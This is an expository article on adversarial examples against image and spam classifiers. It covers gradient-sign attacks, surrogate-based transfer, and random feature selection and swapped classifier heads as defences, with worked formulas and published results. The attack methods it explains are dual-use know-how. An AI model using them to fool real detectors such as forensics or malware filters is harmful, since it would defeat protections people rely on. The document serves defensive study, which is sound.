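# Random feature selection and changed classifiers as defences against transferred attacks on neural networks

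## What an attacker knows about a classifier, and how attacks carry over between classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a well-known image network labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts hard to see, and got the network to label every photograph an ostrich. They had a copy of the network, so they could compute the changes directly. In a transfer attack, an attacker without a copy builds the adversarial example on another model and hopes that it also works on the real one. The model used to build the example is the source network, and the model the defender uses is the target classifier. A source network that the attacker trains or obtains as a stand-in for a target they cannot see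 is called a surrogate.

One family of defences tries to stop attacks from transferring from the attacker's source model to the defender's target model. The defender keeps most of a trained network and changes only the part that makes the final decision. In random feature selection, that part uses a secret random subset of the network's internal features. Alternatively, the defender can replace it with a different kind of classifier, usually a support vector machine. Whether either change stops an attack depends on how similar the two models remain and how much the attacker knows.

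### The parts of a network

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, consists of a feature extractor followed by a classifier head. In the feature extractor, convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and compute how strongly each patch matches each filter, and pooling layers shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. After several rounds of this, a flatten layer turns the remaining stack of small grids into a vector of n numbers, called the features. The classifier head is normally a few fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs passed through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives one score per class. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an image x and h is the head, the whole network is h(φ(x)).

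The split between a network's head and its other layers can be very uneven. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks that detect whether someone has resized or filtered an image. One has three convolutional, three pooling and three fully connected layers. The other has nine convolutional layers, two pooling layers and one fully connected layer, so a defender who replaced its head would leave nearly all of the network unchanged.

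The head does not have to be a neural network either. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which trains a separate classifier on the output of a deep network's second-to-last layer to recognise 28 household objects. In their tests, that classifier was a support vector machine.

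### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the widest margin it can. In the linear version it computes a score

$$g(v) = w \cdot v + b$$

for a feature vector v, and the sign of the score gives the class. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary. Many flat boundaries may separate the same training data, and the SVM takes the one that lies farthest from the nearest training points on either side. For more than two classes, a common method is to train one SVM per class against all the others and pick the highest score.

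Flat boundaries are often too crude, and a kernel bends them. With a Gaussian kernel (many papers write "RBF") the score becomes

$$g(v) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(v, v_i) + b, \qquad K(v, v_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert v - v_i \rVert^2).$$

Here the v_i are training examples, the y_i are their labels (+1 or −1), and the α_i are learned weights, which are zero for examples well clear of the boundary. K equals 1 when v coincides with a training example and falls towards 0 as the two move apart, at a rate set by γ. Each training example with a nonzero weight shifts the output towards its own class, and nearby examples count for more.

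The Gaussian kernel has a computable gradient, and an attacker who follows it gets past the SVM's curved boundary. Biggio and Roli recount that this boundary was considered secure for a while. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a Gaussian SVM, and the most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They wrongly guessed that the nonlinear transformation hid the features from the attacker. In fact, their attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. When the SVM sits on top of a network, an attacker can use the chain rule to compute the gradient back through φ to the pixels.

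The iCub experiment raises a harder problem for defences that change only the head. As the permitted change to the image grew, accuracy fell for both the linear and the Gaussian SVM. A third version, which rejected inputs whose features lay far from all training data, helped only against small changes. With larger changes, the features of the attacked image became indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker wanted, even though the image still looked nothing like that class. Biggio and Roli conclude that a repair has to change the deeper layers, not only the last ones. If an attack moves φ(x) fully into the region of another class, any head that uses those features will misclassify the image, even if the attacker knows nothing about that head. Changing the head can help only if the attack moves the features less far, or in a direction specific to the old head.

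### Building an adversarial example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score w·x to explain why tiny changes to an input matter. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no component of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker does best with η = ε sign(w), which shifts every component in the direction that raises the score. With d input values and an average weight size m, the score then changes by εmd. This effect grows with d while ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes to a large image add up to a large change in the score.

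Networks are not linear, but the authors argue that they behave linearly enough for the same trick. Let J(x, y) be the cost that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the true label y a low probability. One gradient-sign step is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the cost, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. It was tested on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a simple linear-type classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

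The iterated form, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced as the "basic iterative method" and others call I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Clip resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest value within that limit. In the original experiments, α was one grey level.

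How well an attack transfers depends a good deal on when it stops and which result is kept. Barni and colleagues ran up to ten steps, stopped as soon as the source network made a mistake, tried several strengths, and kept the result with the least distortion. An attack chosen this way only just works on the source network. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already warned against this in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013). A sample that barely crosses the decision boundary fails once the defender shifts the threshold a little, so a sensible attacker keeps going until the classifier is confidently wrong. Replacing a network's head also moves the boundary, so testing with barely successful attacks will make almost any such defence look stronger than it is.

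Four other attacks recur in this literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes essentially the same clipped steps but, in the account of the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), restarts from many points around the input.
- L-BFGS, the method of Szegedy and colleagues, takes its name from a general optimisation routine and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
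- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works out which pixels matter most to the decision and changes only those, often by a lot.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty for not yet having fooled the classifier; Topcuoglu and Lunsford (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 6*, a set of university lecture notes, credit it with breaking a defence that had looked nearly perfect.

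### Measuring damage and success

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is the usual measure of how little an image has changed. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel. A higher PSNR means less change. If every pixel changes by 1% of the full range, the PSNR is 40 dB; at 0.1% it is 60 dB. Barni and colleagues measured almost exactly 40 dB for attacks at the 1% strength, and they could see artefacts in smooth parts of the image. Because PSNR averages over all pixels, it hides large changes to a few of them. One of their JSMA attacks had a higher PSNR, about 46 dB, but changed the most affected pixel by 58 grey levels on average.

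The outcome of an attack can be described by accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs that the target still classifies correctly, or by attack success rate, the share that fool it. The two add up to 100% only if both count the same inputs. Some authors attack only images that the classifier originally got right, others attack the whole test set, and some count success on the target only for attacks that had already succeeded on the source. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that with two classes, aiming for a particular wrong answer is the same as aiming for any wrong answer. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced two-class set, so a detector with 55% accuracy under attack does little better than guessing.

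Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength instead of reporting a single figure, because two classifiers can have similar accuracy at one strength and different accuracy at another.

### Levels of knowledge

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues defined two kinds of attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model itself. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, and must collect similar data and train a surrogate.

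The team attacked PDF malware detectors by adding keywords to malicious files. With perfect knowledge, an attacker needed only five to ten additions to get nearly every file past a linear SVM. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a surrogate on just 100 files, labelled by the target, and did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked far more robust than SVMs, in large part because the attack stalled on them. Away from the boundary a network's score can be almost flat, so there was no gradient to follow. When the team added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again.

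*Wild Patterns* later split knowledge into four components, which makes finer distinctions possible.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Type of classifier | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), surrogate data | Similar data | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), surrogate learner | Similar data | Known | Stand-in | Estimated |
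| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Similar data | Partly known | Stand-in | Estimated |

An attacker knows more than even the last row suggests. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels.

Authors do not use these labels consistently, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone exactly what an attacker had. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who has the architecture, the training data and the full list of features, and lacks only the subset that the defender drew. The limited-knowledge attacker of 2013 had the features but not the training data. Barni and colleagues apply the phrase to anyone with partial information about the network. In some papers "black-box" means that the attacker can send the target queries and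 read its answers, while in others it means no contact with the target at all. "Semi-white-box" and similar compounds have no settled meaning.

### How transfer came to light

There is some dispute about who found transfer first. Biggio and Roli say the PDF study demonstrated it first, using a surrogate and a target that were the same kind of classifier trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues found it independently in the same year.

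They divided the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks, two on the first half and one on the second. Then they made minimal adversarial examples for one of the first two. These fooled that network every time, the differently built network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and the network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar size caused about 2.4% errors. They then enlarged the perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. The success rate rose to 98% on the network trained on the same half and 43% on the one trained on the other half, while random noise of the new size still caused less than 3% errors. The minimal perturbations had pointed in a direction that also worked against the other networks, but most were too small to fool them.

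Changing the type of classifier does not reliably stop transfer either. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), linear SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST, then tested the adversarial examples made for each on all the others. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of those made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks misclassified the fewest, between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source classifier. A majority vote of all five still misclassified up to 44.14%. They also attacked two commercial services whose workings they could not see. After using 800 queries to train a surrogate, they got Amazon's classifier to misclassify 96.19% of the attacked digits and Google's to misclassify 88.94%.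 These high rates come from an easy data set and perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) compared 50 neural networks with 50 linear SVMs, again on MNIST, and found that transfer depended on direction. Examples made on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, while examples made on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. A defender who replaces a neural head with an SVM is exposed to transfer from network to SVM. However, the SVMs in this study worked on raw pixels and shared nothing with the networks used to attack them. An SVM head that uses the attacked network's features has much more in common with the source, which ought to make transfer easier.

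Researchers still disagree about why attacks transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to linearity, because models that behave almost linearly and fit the same task tend to be sensitive to the same directions. The 2020 cyber-security survey favours Ilyas and colleagues' later proposal that the data contain patterns that predict the label but break under tiny changes, and that any accurate model will learn these patterns, whatever its architecture. Both accounts suggest that a new head trained on the old features and data will inherit much of the old weakness. However, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that transfer declined as networks grew larger and as they were trained against stronger attacks. In image forensics, attacks often fail to transfer at all.

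*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some hardened against adversarial examples. For both kinds of target, attacks did more damage when the surrogate was of the same kind. An attacker therefore benefits from any hint about which kind the defender uses, because it helps in choosing a matching surrogate.

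### A secret key and a secret design

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People sell designs, publish them or work them out from the outside, and a leaked design is hard to replace. A key is a short piece of random information that the owner can easily change.

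Random feature selection can satisfy the principle in theory. The design is the procedure of extracting n features, drawing k of them at random and training a head on those k. The key is whatever determines the draw, and Chen and colleagues call the random subset a kind of secret key. Biggio and Roli, however, class randomisation as "security by obscurity", along with hiding the training data and choosing classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer. They also note that attackers easily got round one such defence, which hid the gradient, by working on a surrogate.

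Which of the two descriptions applies depends on the attack that the defence has to survive. If the attacker works on the original, complete network and doesn't allow for dropped features or an SVM, a failed attack shows how much protection a secret design gives. Testing the key requires giving the attacker the design: k, n, the type of head and the training data. The attacker can then draw their own feature subsets, train a head on each, and look for a perturbation that fools most of the heads. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence but not of the key.

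The number of possible keys is a poor guide to how well the defence works. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100, and no attacker will try them all, but the attacker does not need to find the key if one perturbation works under most keys. Decrypting a message with the wrong key yields gibberish, whereas heads trained on different subsets must all classify ordinary images correctly for the defence to be useful. They therefore agree on nearly all the inputs anyone has checked. The secret protects the classifier only if these heads disagree on attacked images.

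## 2018: choosing hand-designed features at random as a secret key

How the features relate to one another determines whether classifiers trained on different random subsets of them disagree about attacked images. Chen and colleagues developed a theory of this and tested it in image forensics, where an analyst must decide whether someone has processed a photograph, for instance by evening out its contrast. Processing leaves weak statistical traces among neighbouring pixels, and people who want to hide it have learned to remove them. Analysts then built detectors for the traces left by the removal, which led to new ways of hiding those traces. Chen and colleagues saw no predictable end to this cycle and looked for a lasting advantage for the analyst.

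Their proposal leaves the type of detector alone and applies random feature selection to n features that experts designed for the task.

The attacker has the training data and the full list of features, but doesn't know which features were drawn and cannot send images to the detector to watch the results. The attacker tries to make a manipulated image pass as an original with as little distortion as possible. In the theory and some of the tests, the attacker may even edit the feature vector directly. A real forger usually can't do that, because there may be no image whose features match the edited vector, so the assumption favours the attacker.

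The model is less clear about what the attacker knows of the defence. Chen and colleagues mostly have the attacker work on the detector with all n features, because the attacker may not know that the defender randomises anything. The paper therefore tests a secret design and a secret key together, except in one attack on an averaged classifier.

### Forerunners

Researchers first used random subsets of features to make classifiers more accurate. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, built many decision trees, each on its own random selection of features, and found that accuracy on new data improved as the classifier grew. All the trees contribute to the result, and the selections do not need to be secret.

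The idea of hiding something from an attacker came from computer security. In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, suggested placing a classifier's decision boundary partly at random. Two years later Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, gave the suggestion a formal basis by weighing the attacker's gain from evasion against the effort it takes. Suppose that getting a spam message through is worth 5 to the spammer, and that the filter uses one of two boundaries with equal probability. Getting past the nearer boundary takes effort equivalent to 3, and getting past the farther one takes 6. A spammer who knows that the filter uses the nearer boundary has a net gain of 2 from evading it. A spammer who doesn't know which boundary is in use loses 0.5 on average by spending 3, because the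 message gets through only half the time, and loses 1 by spending 6, which always gets it through. This spammer does best to leave the message unmodified, even if the filter is using the nearer boundary.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 separate rules. They prepared 100 alternative sets of weights for the rules, each from an SVM trained on 1,000 randomly drawn emails, and let the filter use one set. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and that each was equally likely. With no evasion, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. A spammer who knew the chosen set got 19.55% of spam through, and a spammer who didn't know it got 11.21% through. This is a proper test of a key because the second spammer lacked only the choice itself, and keeping that choice secret reduced the missed spam by about 43%. The size of the reduction depends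 on how much effort it takes to change a message. Biggio and colleagues had no data on that effort and assumed that it equals the reduction in the filter's score.

The same paper names random subspaces as another way to hide a decision boundary. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) then tried them as a way to make linear classifiers harder to evade in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, and reported only some hints that they help.

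In multimedia hashing, which computes short fingerprints of images for authentication, a secret key generates a random matrix, and the system projects the image onto its rows. Forensic traces are so weak that completely random directions would miss them. Chen and colleagues therefore choose at random only among features that already capture the traces.

### Fewer features can make evasion easier

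Using k features means discarding the other n − k, and earlier work had found that this can weaken a classifier. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on emails from the company Enron, using between 5 and 1,000 features, and had a simulated spammer search for the smallest change that would get a message through. The usual practice is to stop adding features when error stops falling, but the best number tended to be higher when there was an attacker. Spammers did better when they could replace a feature with an equivalent, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance", because a filter that has dropped the substitute from its list doesn't register the swap.

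In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in a journal in 2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues measure security as the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over samples. They selected features to keep both this number and the accuracy high. At every subset size, spammers had to change more words to evade the resulting filter than to evade one with features selected for accuracy alone. But a spammer who knew the selected features and could change 20 words in an email could evade the filter almost every time, using only a surrogate trained on 500 emails.

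*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018), by contrast, presents feature selection as a way to reduce evasion. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since distances in spaces with different numbers of dimensions are not directly comparable. The 2018 paper therefore compares models by the smallest distortion needed for a successful attack, normalised to account for the number of features.

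The attackers in the studies by Li and Vorobeychik and by Zhang and colleagues could query the classifier or already knew its features. Chen and colleagues note, when discussing the work of Zhang and colleagues, that the attacker in their own study does not know the subset. A small k makes an attack on all n features less likely to carry over while the subset stays secret, but it leaves the attacker less to change if the subset leaks. If the features are independent and equally informative, the distance from a typical manipulated image to the boundary shrinks in proportion to √(k/n). An attacker who learns which 30 of 300 features the detector uses then needs only about 32% of the distortion required to evade a detector that uses all 300.

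A similar problem affected Anagram, a network intrusion detector whose designers had proposed using a secret mask to decide how it processes each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker could recover the mask by sending the detector inputs for a short time. Knowing the mask made evasion easier than it would have been without randomisation.

### A Gaussian model of the defence

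Chen and colleagues treat the features as random numbers to work out when an attack transfers. They assume that the feature vector v follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean u for a manipulated image and −u for an original. Using opposite means loses no generality, because shifting the origin can always produce them. They also assume that both distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, but this assumption does make the model less general.

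If manipulated and original images are equally common, the best possible detector computes the score

$$\rho = w \cdot v, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} u,$$

and reports a manipulation when ρ is positive. The weights w favour features that separate the two classes well compared with their noise, and they correct for noise that several features share. For manipulated images, the score has mean

$$x = u^T \Sigma^{-1} u$$

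and its variance is also x. The mean therefore lies z = √x standard deviations above zero, and the detector errs with probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At z = 4 that is about 3 errors in 100,000.

Random feature selection keeps k of the n entries. Write S for the matrix that picks them out, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so that the reduced vector is v_r = Sv, its mean is u_r = Su and its covariance is Σ_r = SΣSᵀ. The best detector for the reduced vector has the same form as before, with

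$$y = u_r^T \Sigma_r^{-1} u_r, \qquad \eta = \frac{y}{x}, \qquad z_r = \sqrt{\eta}\, z.$$

The ratio η is the share of the evidence that remains after the random selection. It cannot exceed 1, and it falls as k falls, so the reduced detector makes more errors on ordinary images. Chen and colleagues call this a loss of robustness, as opposed to a loss of security.

The attacker moves v straight towards the boundary of the full detector:

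$$v^* = v - \alpha\, \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

An attack of strength α = 1 moves the vector to the boundary by the shortest route. The full detector's score after the attack is (1 − α)ρ, so any α above 1 turns a positive score negative and the attack always succeeds.

The reduced detector gives the attacked vector the score A − θB. Here A is the score it would have given without the attack, B = w·v is the score of the full detector, and

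$$\theta = \alpha\, \frac{u_r^T \Sigma_r^{-1} w_r}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad w_r = S w.$$

So θ measures how much of the push arrives at the reduced detector. A has mean y and variance y, and B has mean x and variance x. Their covariance works out as y, because Σw = u. It follows that the attacked score has mean y − θx and variance y + θ²x − 2θy, which is Lemma 1 of the paper. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

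$$z_{att} = z\, \frac{\eta - \theta}{\sqrt{\eta + \theta^2 - 2\eta\theta}}.$$

The attack succeeds with probability Φ(−z_att). This probability is above one half exactly when θ > η, meaning that more of the push than of the evidence remains after the random draw.

The paper acknowledges one flaw in the formula, which assumes that the attack is applied to every manipulated image. The full detector already mistakes a few of these images for originals, and attacking them would correct the mistake, so a sensible attacker would leave them alone. When z is well above 1, there are too few such images for the difference to matter much.

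### Independent features and stronger attacks

If the features are independent and have equal variance, θ equals αη and the formula shrinks to

$$z_{att} = \frac{z\,(1 - \alpha)}{\sqrt{1/\eta + \alpha^2 - 2\alpha}}.$$

Chen and colleagues plotted this case for n = 300 and z = 4, with attacks of strength 1.2 and 2. The percentages below are calculated from the formula rather than taken from the paper, and assume that all features are equally informative, so that η = k/n.

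| Features used (k of 300) | Error without attack | Attack success, α = 1.2 | Attack success, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% | 66% |

For k = 30, η is 0.1. Without an attack, z_r = √0.1 × 4 ≈ 1.26, which gives an error of about 10%. The attack succeeds about 60% of the time at α = 1.2, where z_att = −0.8/√9.04 ≈ −0.27, and about 90% of the time at α = 2, where z_att = −4/√10 ≈ −1.26.

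A stronger attack reverses most of the drop in success rate from almost 100% to 60%, so the defence is less useful than that drop suggests. With independent features, an attack of strength 2 moves each manipulated image to its mirror position on the other side of the boundary, which gives the attacked images exactly the same distribution as real originals. The reduced detector passes 90% of them because it passes 90% of real originals, which is why the 90% and 10% add up to 100%. No other selection of features could tell the two groups apart, whether or not the attacker knew the selection. This attack requires twice the minimal distortion.

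An attack of strength exactly 1 succeeds half the time for any k below n, even if the defender drops only one of 300 features. In a test that uses only such minimal attacks, random selection would appear to halve the success rate, but almost any retraining would have done the same.

Chen and colleagues also simulated random projection, which replaces the k selected features with k random mixtures of all n features. It performed no differently from selection, here or with correlated features. They preferred selection because the detector has to compute only the k features it uses, whereas a random mixture needs all n.

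### Why correlated features protect better

According to Chen and colleagues, an attack can fail because the part of its perturbation that falls on the selected features is too small to cross the new boundary (a scale mismatch) or points in the wrong direction (an angle mismatch). Independent features with equal variance produce only a scale mismatch, because the perturbation still points straight at the reduced detector's boundary, so a larger perturbation will cross it. Correlated features also produce an angle mismatch. The perturbation then points along SΣ⁻¹u, while the shortest path across the reduced detector's boundary is along Σ_r⁻¹u_r, and the two directions can differ widely.

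A calculation with two features, again not taken from the paper, shows how this happens. Suppose manipulated images have mean u = (1, 0.5), so that a high value of either feature points to manipulation, and both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The full detector's score is then proportional to 2v₁ − v₂. Feature 2 gets a negative weight, although a high value of it is a sign of manipulation, because the two features share most of their noise and feature 2 carries only half as much signal. Subtracting feature 2 removes a lot of noise from feature 1 but little signal.

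The most efficient attack on this detector lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2. At α = 1 it moves the mean from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.8), which lies on the full detector's boundary. A detector that uses only feature 1 still reports a manipulation, though with a lower score. For a detector that uses only feature 2, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. At α = 2 the mean moves to (−0.2, 1.1), which gets past a detector that uses only feature 1 but makes the manipulation even easier to detect if the defender drew feature 2.

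Correlation does not always provide this protection. If the means were (1, 1), both features would get the same positive weight, the attack would lower both, and a detector using either one alone would be as vulnerable as in the independent case. The protection comes from features that the full detector uses differently from a smaller one.

It also comes from the attack that Chen and colleagues analyse, which uses the least distortion needed to beat the full detector and does so by exploiting details that the other detectors do not share. In the example with means (1, 0.5), an attacker who lowered both features in proportion, to just below zero, would beat the full detector and both single-feature detectors at once, with about 1.7 times the minimal distortion.

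For larger numbers of features, they used simulations. They kept n at 300, gave all features the same mean, and generated random covariance matrices, with 500 repetitions. In one version the features had similar variances, as they would after an analyst normalises them. In the other, random scaling factors made the variances more unequal. As k fell, attack success dropped much faster than with independent features. At very small k it rose again towards 50%, because the detector no longer worked even on unattacked images. Using few features therefore reduces accuracy more than in the independent case, and k has to be larger.

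Normalised features gave clearly better protection. Chen and colleagues measured the angle mismatch for 1,000 random combinations of covariance matrix and draw, and found it was much larger with normalised features. For small k, the push was almost at a right angle to the direction that would have worked. Raising α from 1.2 to 2 then made little difference, because it only pushed further in a useless direction. Protection was probably weaker without normalisation because the features with the smallest variance dominate any detector that includes them, so the full and reduced detectors weight their shared features similarly.

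The paper's abstract claims a theoretical proof that random selection increases security significantly, but the formula supports this only under some conditions. The gain is large when the features are correlated and normalised and the attacker targets the full detector, but with independent features and an attack of strength 2, there is no gain beyond the detector's own ordinary errors. Which case is closer to practice depends on the features, and the random matrices in the simulations do not come from any real detector.

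### Tests on manipulated images

The experiments used subtractive pixel adjacency matrix (SPAM) features. These are computed from the differences between neighbouring pixels along horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, clipped to the range −3 to +3, which leaves seven possible values. The features record how often each sequence of three successive differences occurs. There are 7³ = 343 possible sequences, counted once for the horizontal and vertical directions and again for the diagonals, giving n = 686 features. Each pixel difference belongs to several overlapping sequences, so the features are far from independent.

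Chen and colleagues took 2,000 photographs from the RAISE collection, reduced their size by a factor of four, converted them to greyscale, and used 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They built one detector for adaptive histogram equalisation, which evens out contrast region by region, and three for median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The windows were 3, 5 and 7 pixels across. Linear SVMs separated the classes poorly once k fell below 100 to 200, so they were unsuitable for small subsets. All the detectors were therefore SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which makes them nonlinear, unlike the detector in the theory.

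With all 686 features, the four detectors made no mistakes on the test images. Even a single random feature classified about 85% of images correctly for median filtering with the smallest window, and about 70% for histogram equalisation. The features evidently repeat much of the same information, which is why the defender can discard so many of them with little loss of accuracy.

The attacker trained a full-feature SVM on the defender's own training data and attacked it by gradient descent. One attack searched for the smallest change to the feature vector that moved the score past the boundary by a chosen margin. The other, which the same group had published in 2017, changed the pixels themselves. Chen and colleagues tried each attack with three stopping points, labelled 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where lower numbers mean going further past the boundary. Even at the weakest setting, both attacks beat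 the full-feature detectors on every manipulated test image. They then ran the attacked images through detectors with k features, for 13 values of k between 1 and 686, and repeated this for 100 random draws.

When the attacker edited the features directly, the weakest attack lost much of its effect as soon as k dropped below 686. The stronger attacks failed only at smaller k. Part of the measured protection therefore comes from the weakest attack stopping early, much as in the independent model at α = 1.

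The attack on pixels is more realistic, but it transferred less well. At k = 20, it succeeded on 36% to 55% of images for histogram equalisation, depending on the stopping point, and on 29% to 59% for median filtering with the smallest window. Without an attack, the same detectors missed at most about 1% of the equalised images and none of the filtered ones. Since the attack would otherwise succeed every time, random feature selection gives the defender a large improvement with almost no loss of accuracy.

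In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues describe this as a fall in attack success from nearly 100% to less than 40%. That holds only for the low end of both ranges, and at the high end more than half of the attacks succeeded. The spread comes from how far the attacker went past the boundary, so going further still helped. It also helps with independent features, but hardly helps in the simulations with normalised, correlated ones. The real features seem to fall between these two cases. The tests stop at 0.1, so they don't show where success would level off if the attacker distorted the image more.

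The published rates are also averages over 100 draws, but a defender uses only one draw at a time. In the two-feature example, the outcome depended heavily on which feature the defender picked. Some subsets of SPAM features may resist the attack much better than others, and an average does not measure the risk of an unlucky draw.

Chen and colleagues concede that they would have liked an attack success rate below 40%, but argue that the rate they achieved may already deter attackers for whom success is vital. That is plausible for a forger who has a single photograph and a lot to lose if an analyst exposes it, much as a spammer gives up when the odds no longer justify the expense. The defence does not help against someone who can submit a hundred altered images and needs only one to pass.

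They suggested trying larger feature sets and detectors other than SVMs next, and also wanted to extend the approach to deep learning. A convolutional network learns its features during training, so the analyst has no hand-designed list to choose from, and they expected to need other forms of randomisation.

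## 2018 to 2021: attacks on image-forensics networks often fail to transfer

In object recognition, attacks transfer often enough that hiding a network from attackers does little to protect it. Attacks transferred less often in early tests on forensic networks. In *On the vulnerability of deep learning to adversarial attacks*, Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva (2018) attacked networks that identify which camera model took a photograph. According to Barni and colleagues, at most 40% of those attacks transferred to another network, and often far fewer did.

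In November 2018, Barni and colleagues studied whether attacks transfer in simpler, two-class tasks. They considered three cases, in which the target classifier differed from the source network in training data, architecture, or both.

One task was to recognise images shrunk to 80% of their size, and the other was to recognise images put through a median filter with a 5-pixel window. The team used two networks, one shallow and one deep. The first layer of the shallow network can only learn filters that respond to fine detail, which suppresses the content of the picture. The training data were about 2,000 uncompressed photographs from the RAISE collection and about 2,000 phone and tablet pictures with light JPEG compression from the VISION collection. The team trained the shallow network on each collection and the deep one only on RAISE, and used the shallow network to build all the attacks.

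Each test used 500 images attacked with either I-FGSM or JSMA, at a weak or a strong setting. At least 98% of the attacks fooled the source network. The table gives the share that also fooled the target.

| Task | Source → target | I-FGSM, weak | I-FGSM, strong | JSMA, weak | JSMA, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Shallow, RAISE → shallow, VISION | 4.9% | 69.2% | 11% | 78.2% |
| Resizing | Shallow, VISION → shallow, RAISE | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
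| Resizing | Shallow, RAISE → deep, RAISE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Resizing | Shallow, VISION → deep, RAISE | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Median filter | Shallow, RAISE → shallow, VISION | 4% | 84.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Median filter | Shallow, VISION → shallow, RAISE | 7% | 94.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Median filter | Shallow, RAISE → deep, RAISE | 18.1% | 82.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Median filter | Shallow, VISION → deep, RAISE | 0.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

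Only 6 of the 32 rates are above 50%, and the rest are below 20%. Barni and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are generally not transferable in image forensics. But the count depends heavily on which attacks are included. Strong I-FGSM transferred well in five of its eight tests, and on median filtering it succeeded at least about 80% of the time, whatever the mismatch.

JSMA transferred in only one test. Barni and colleagues think that, with so few pixels changed, it overfits the source network.

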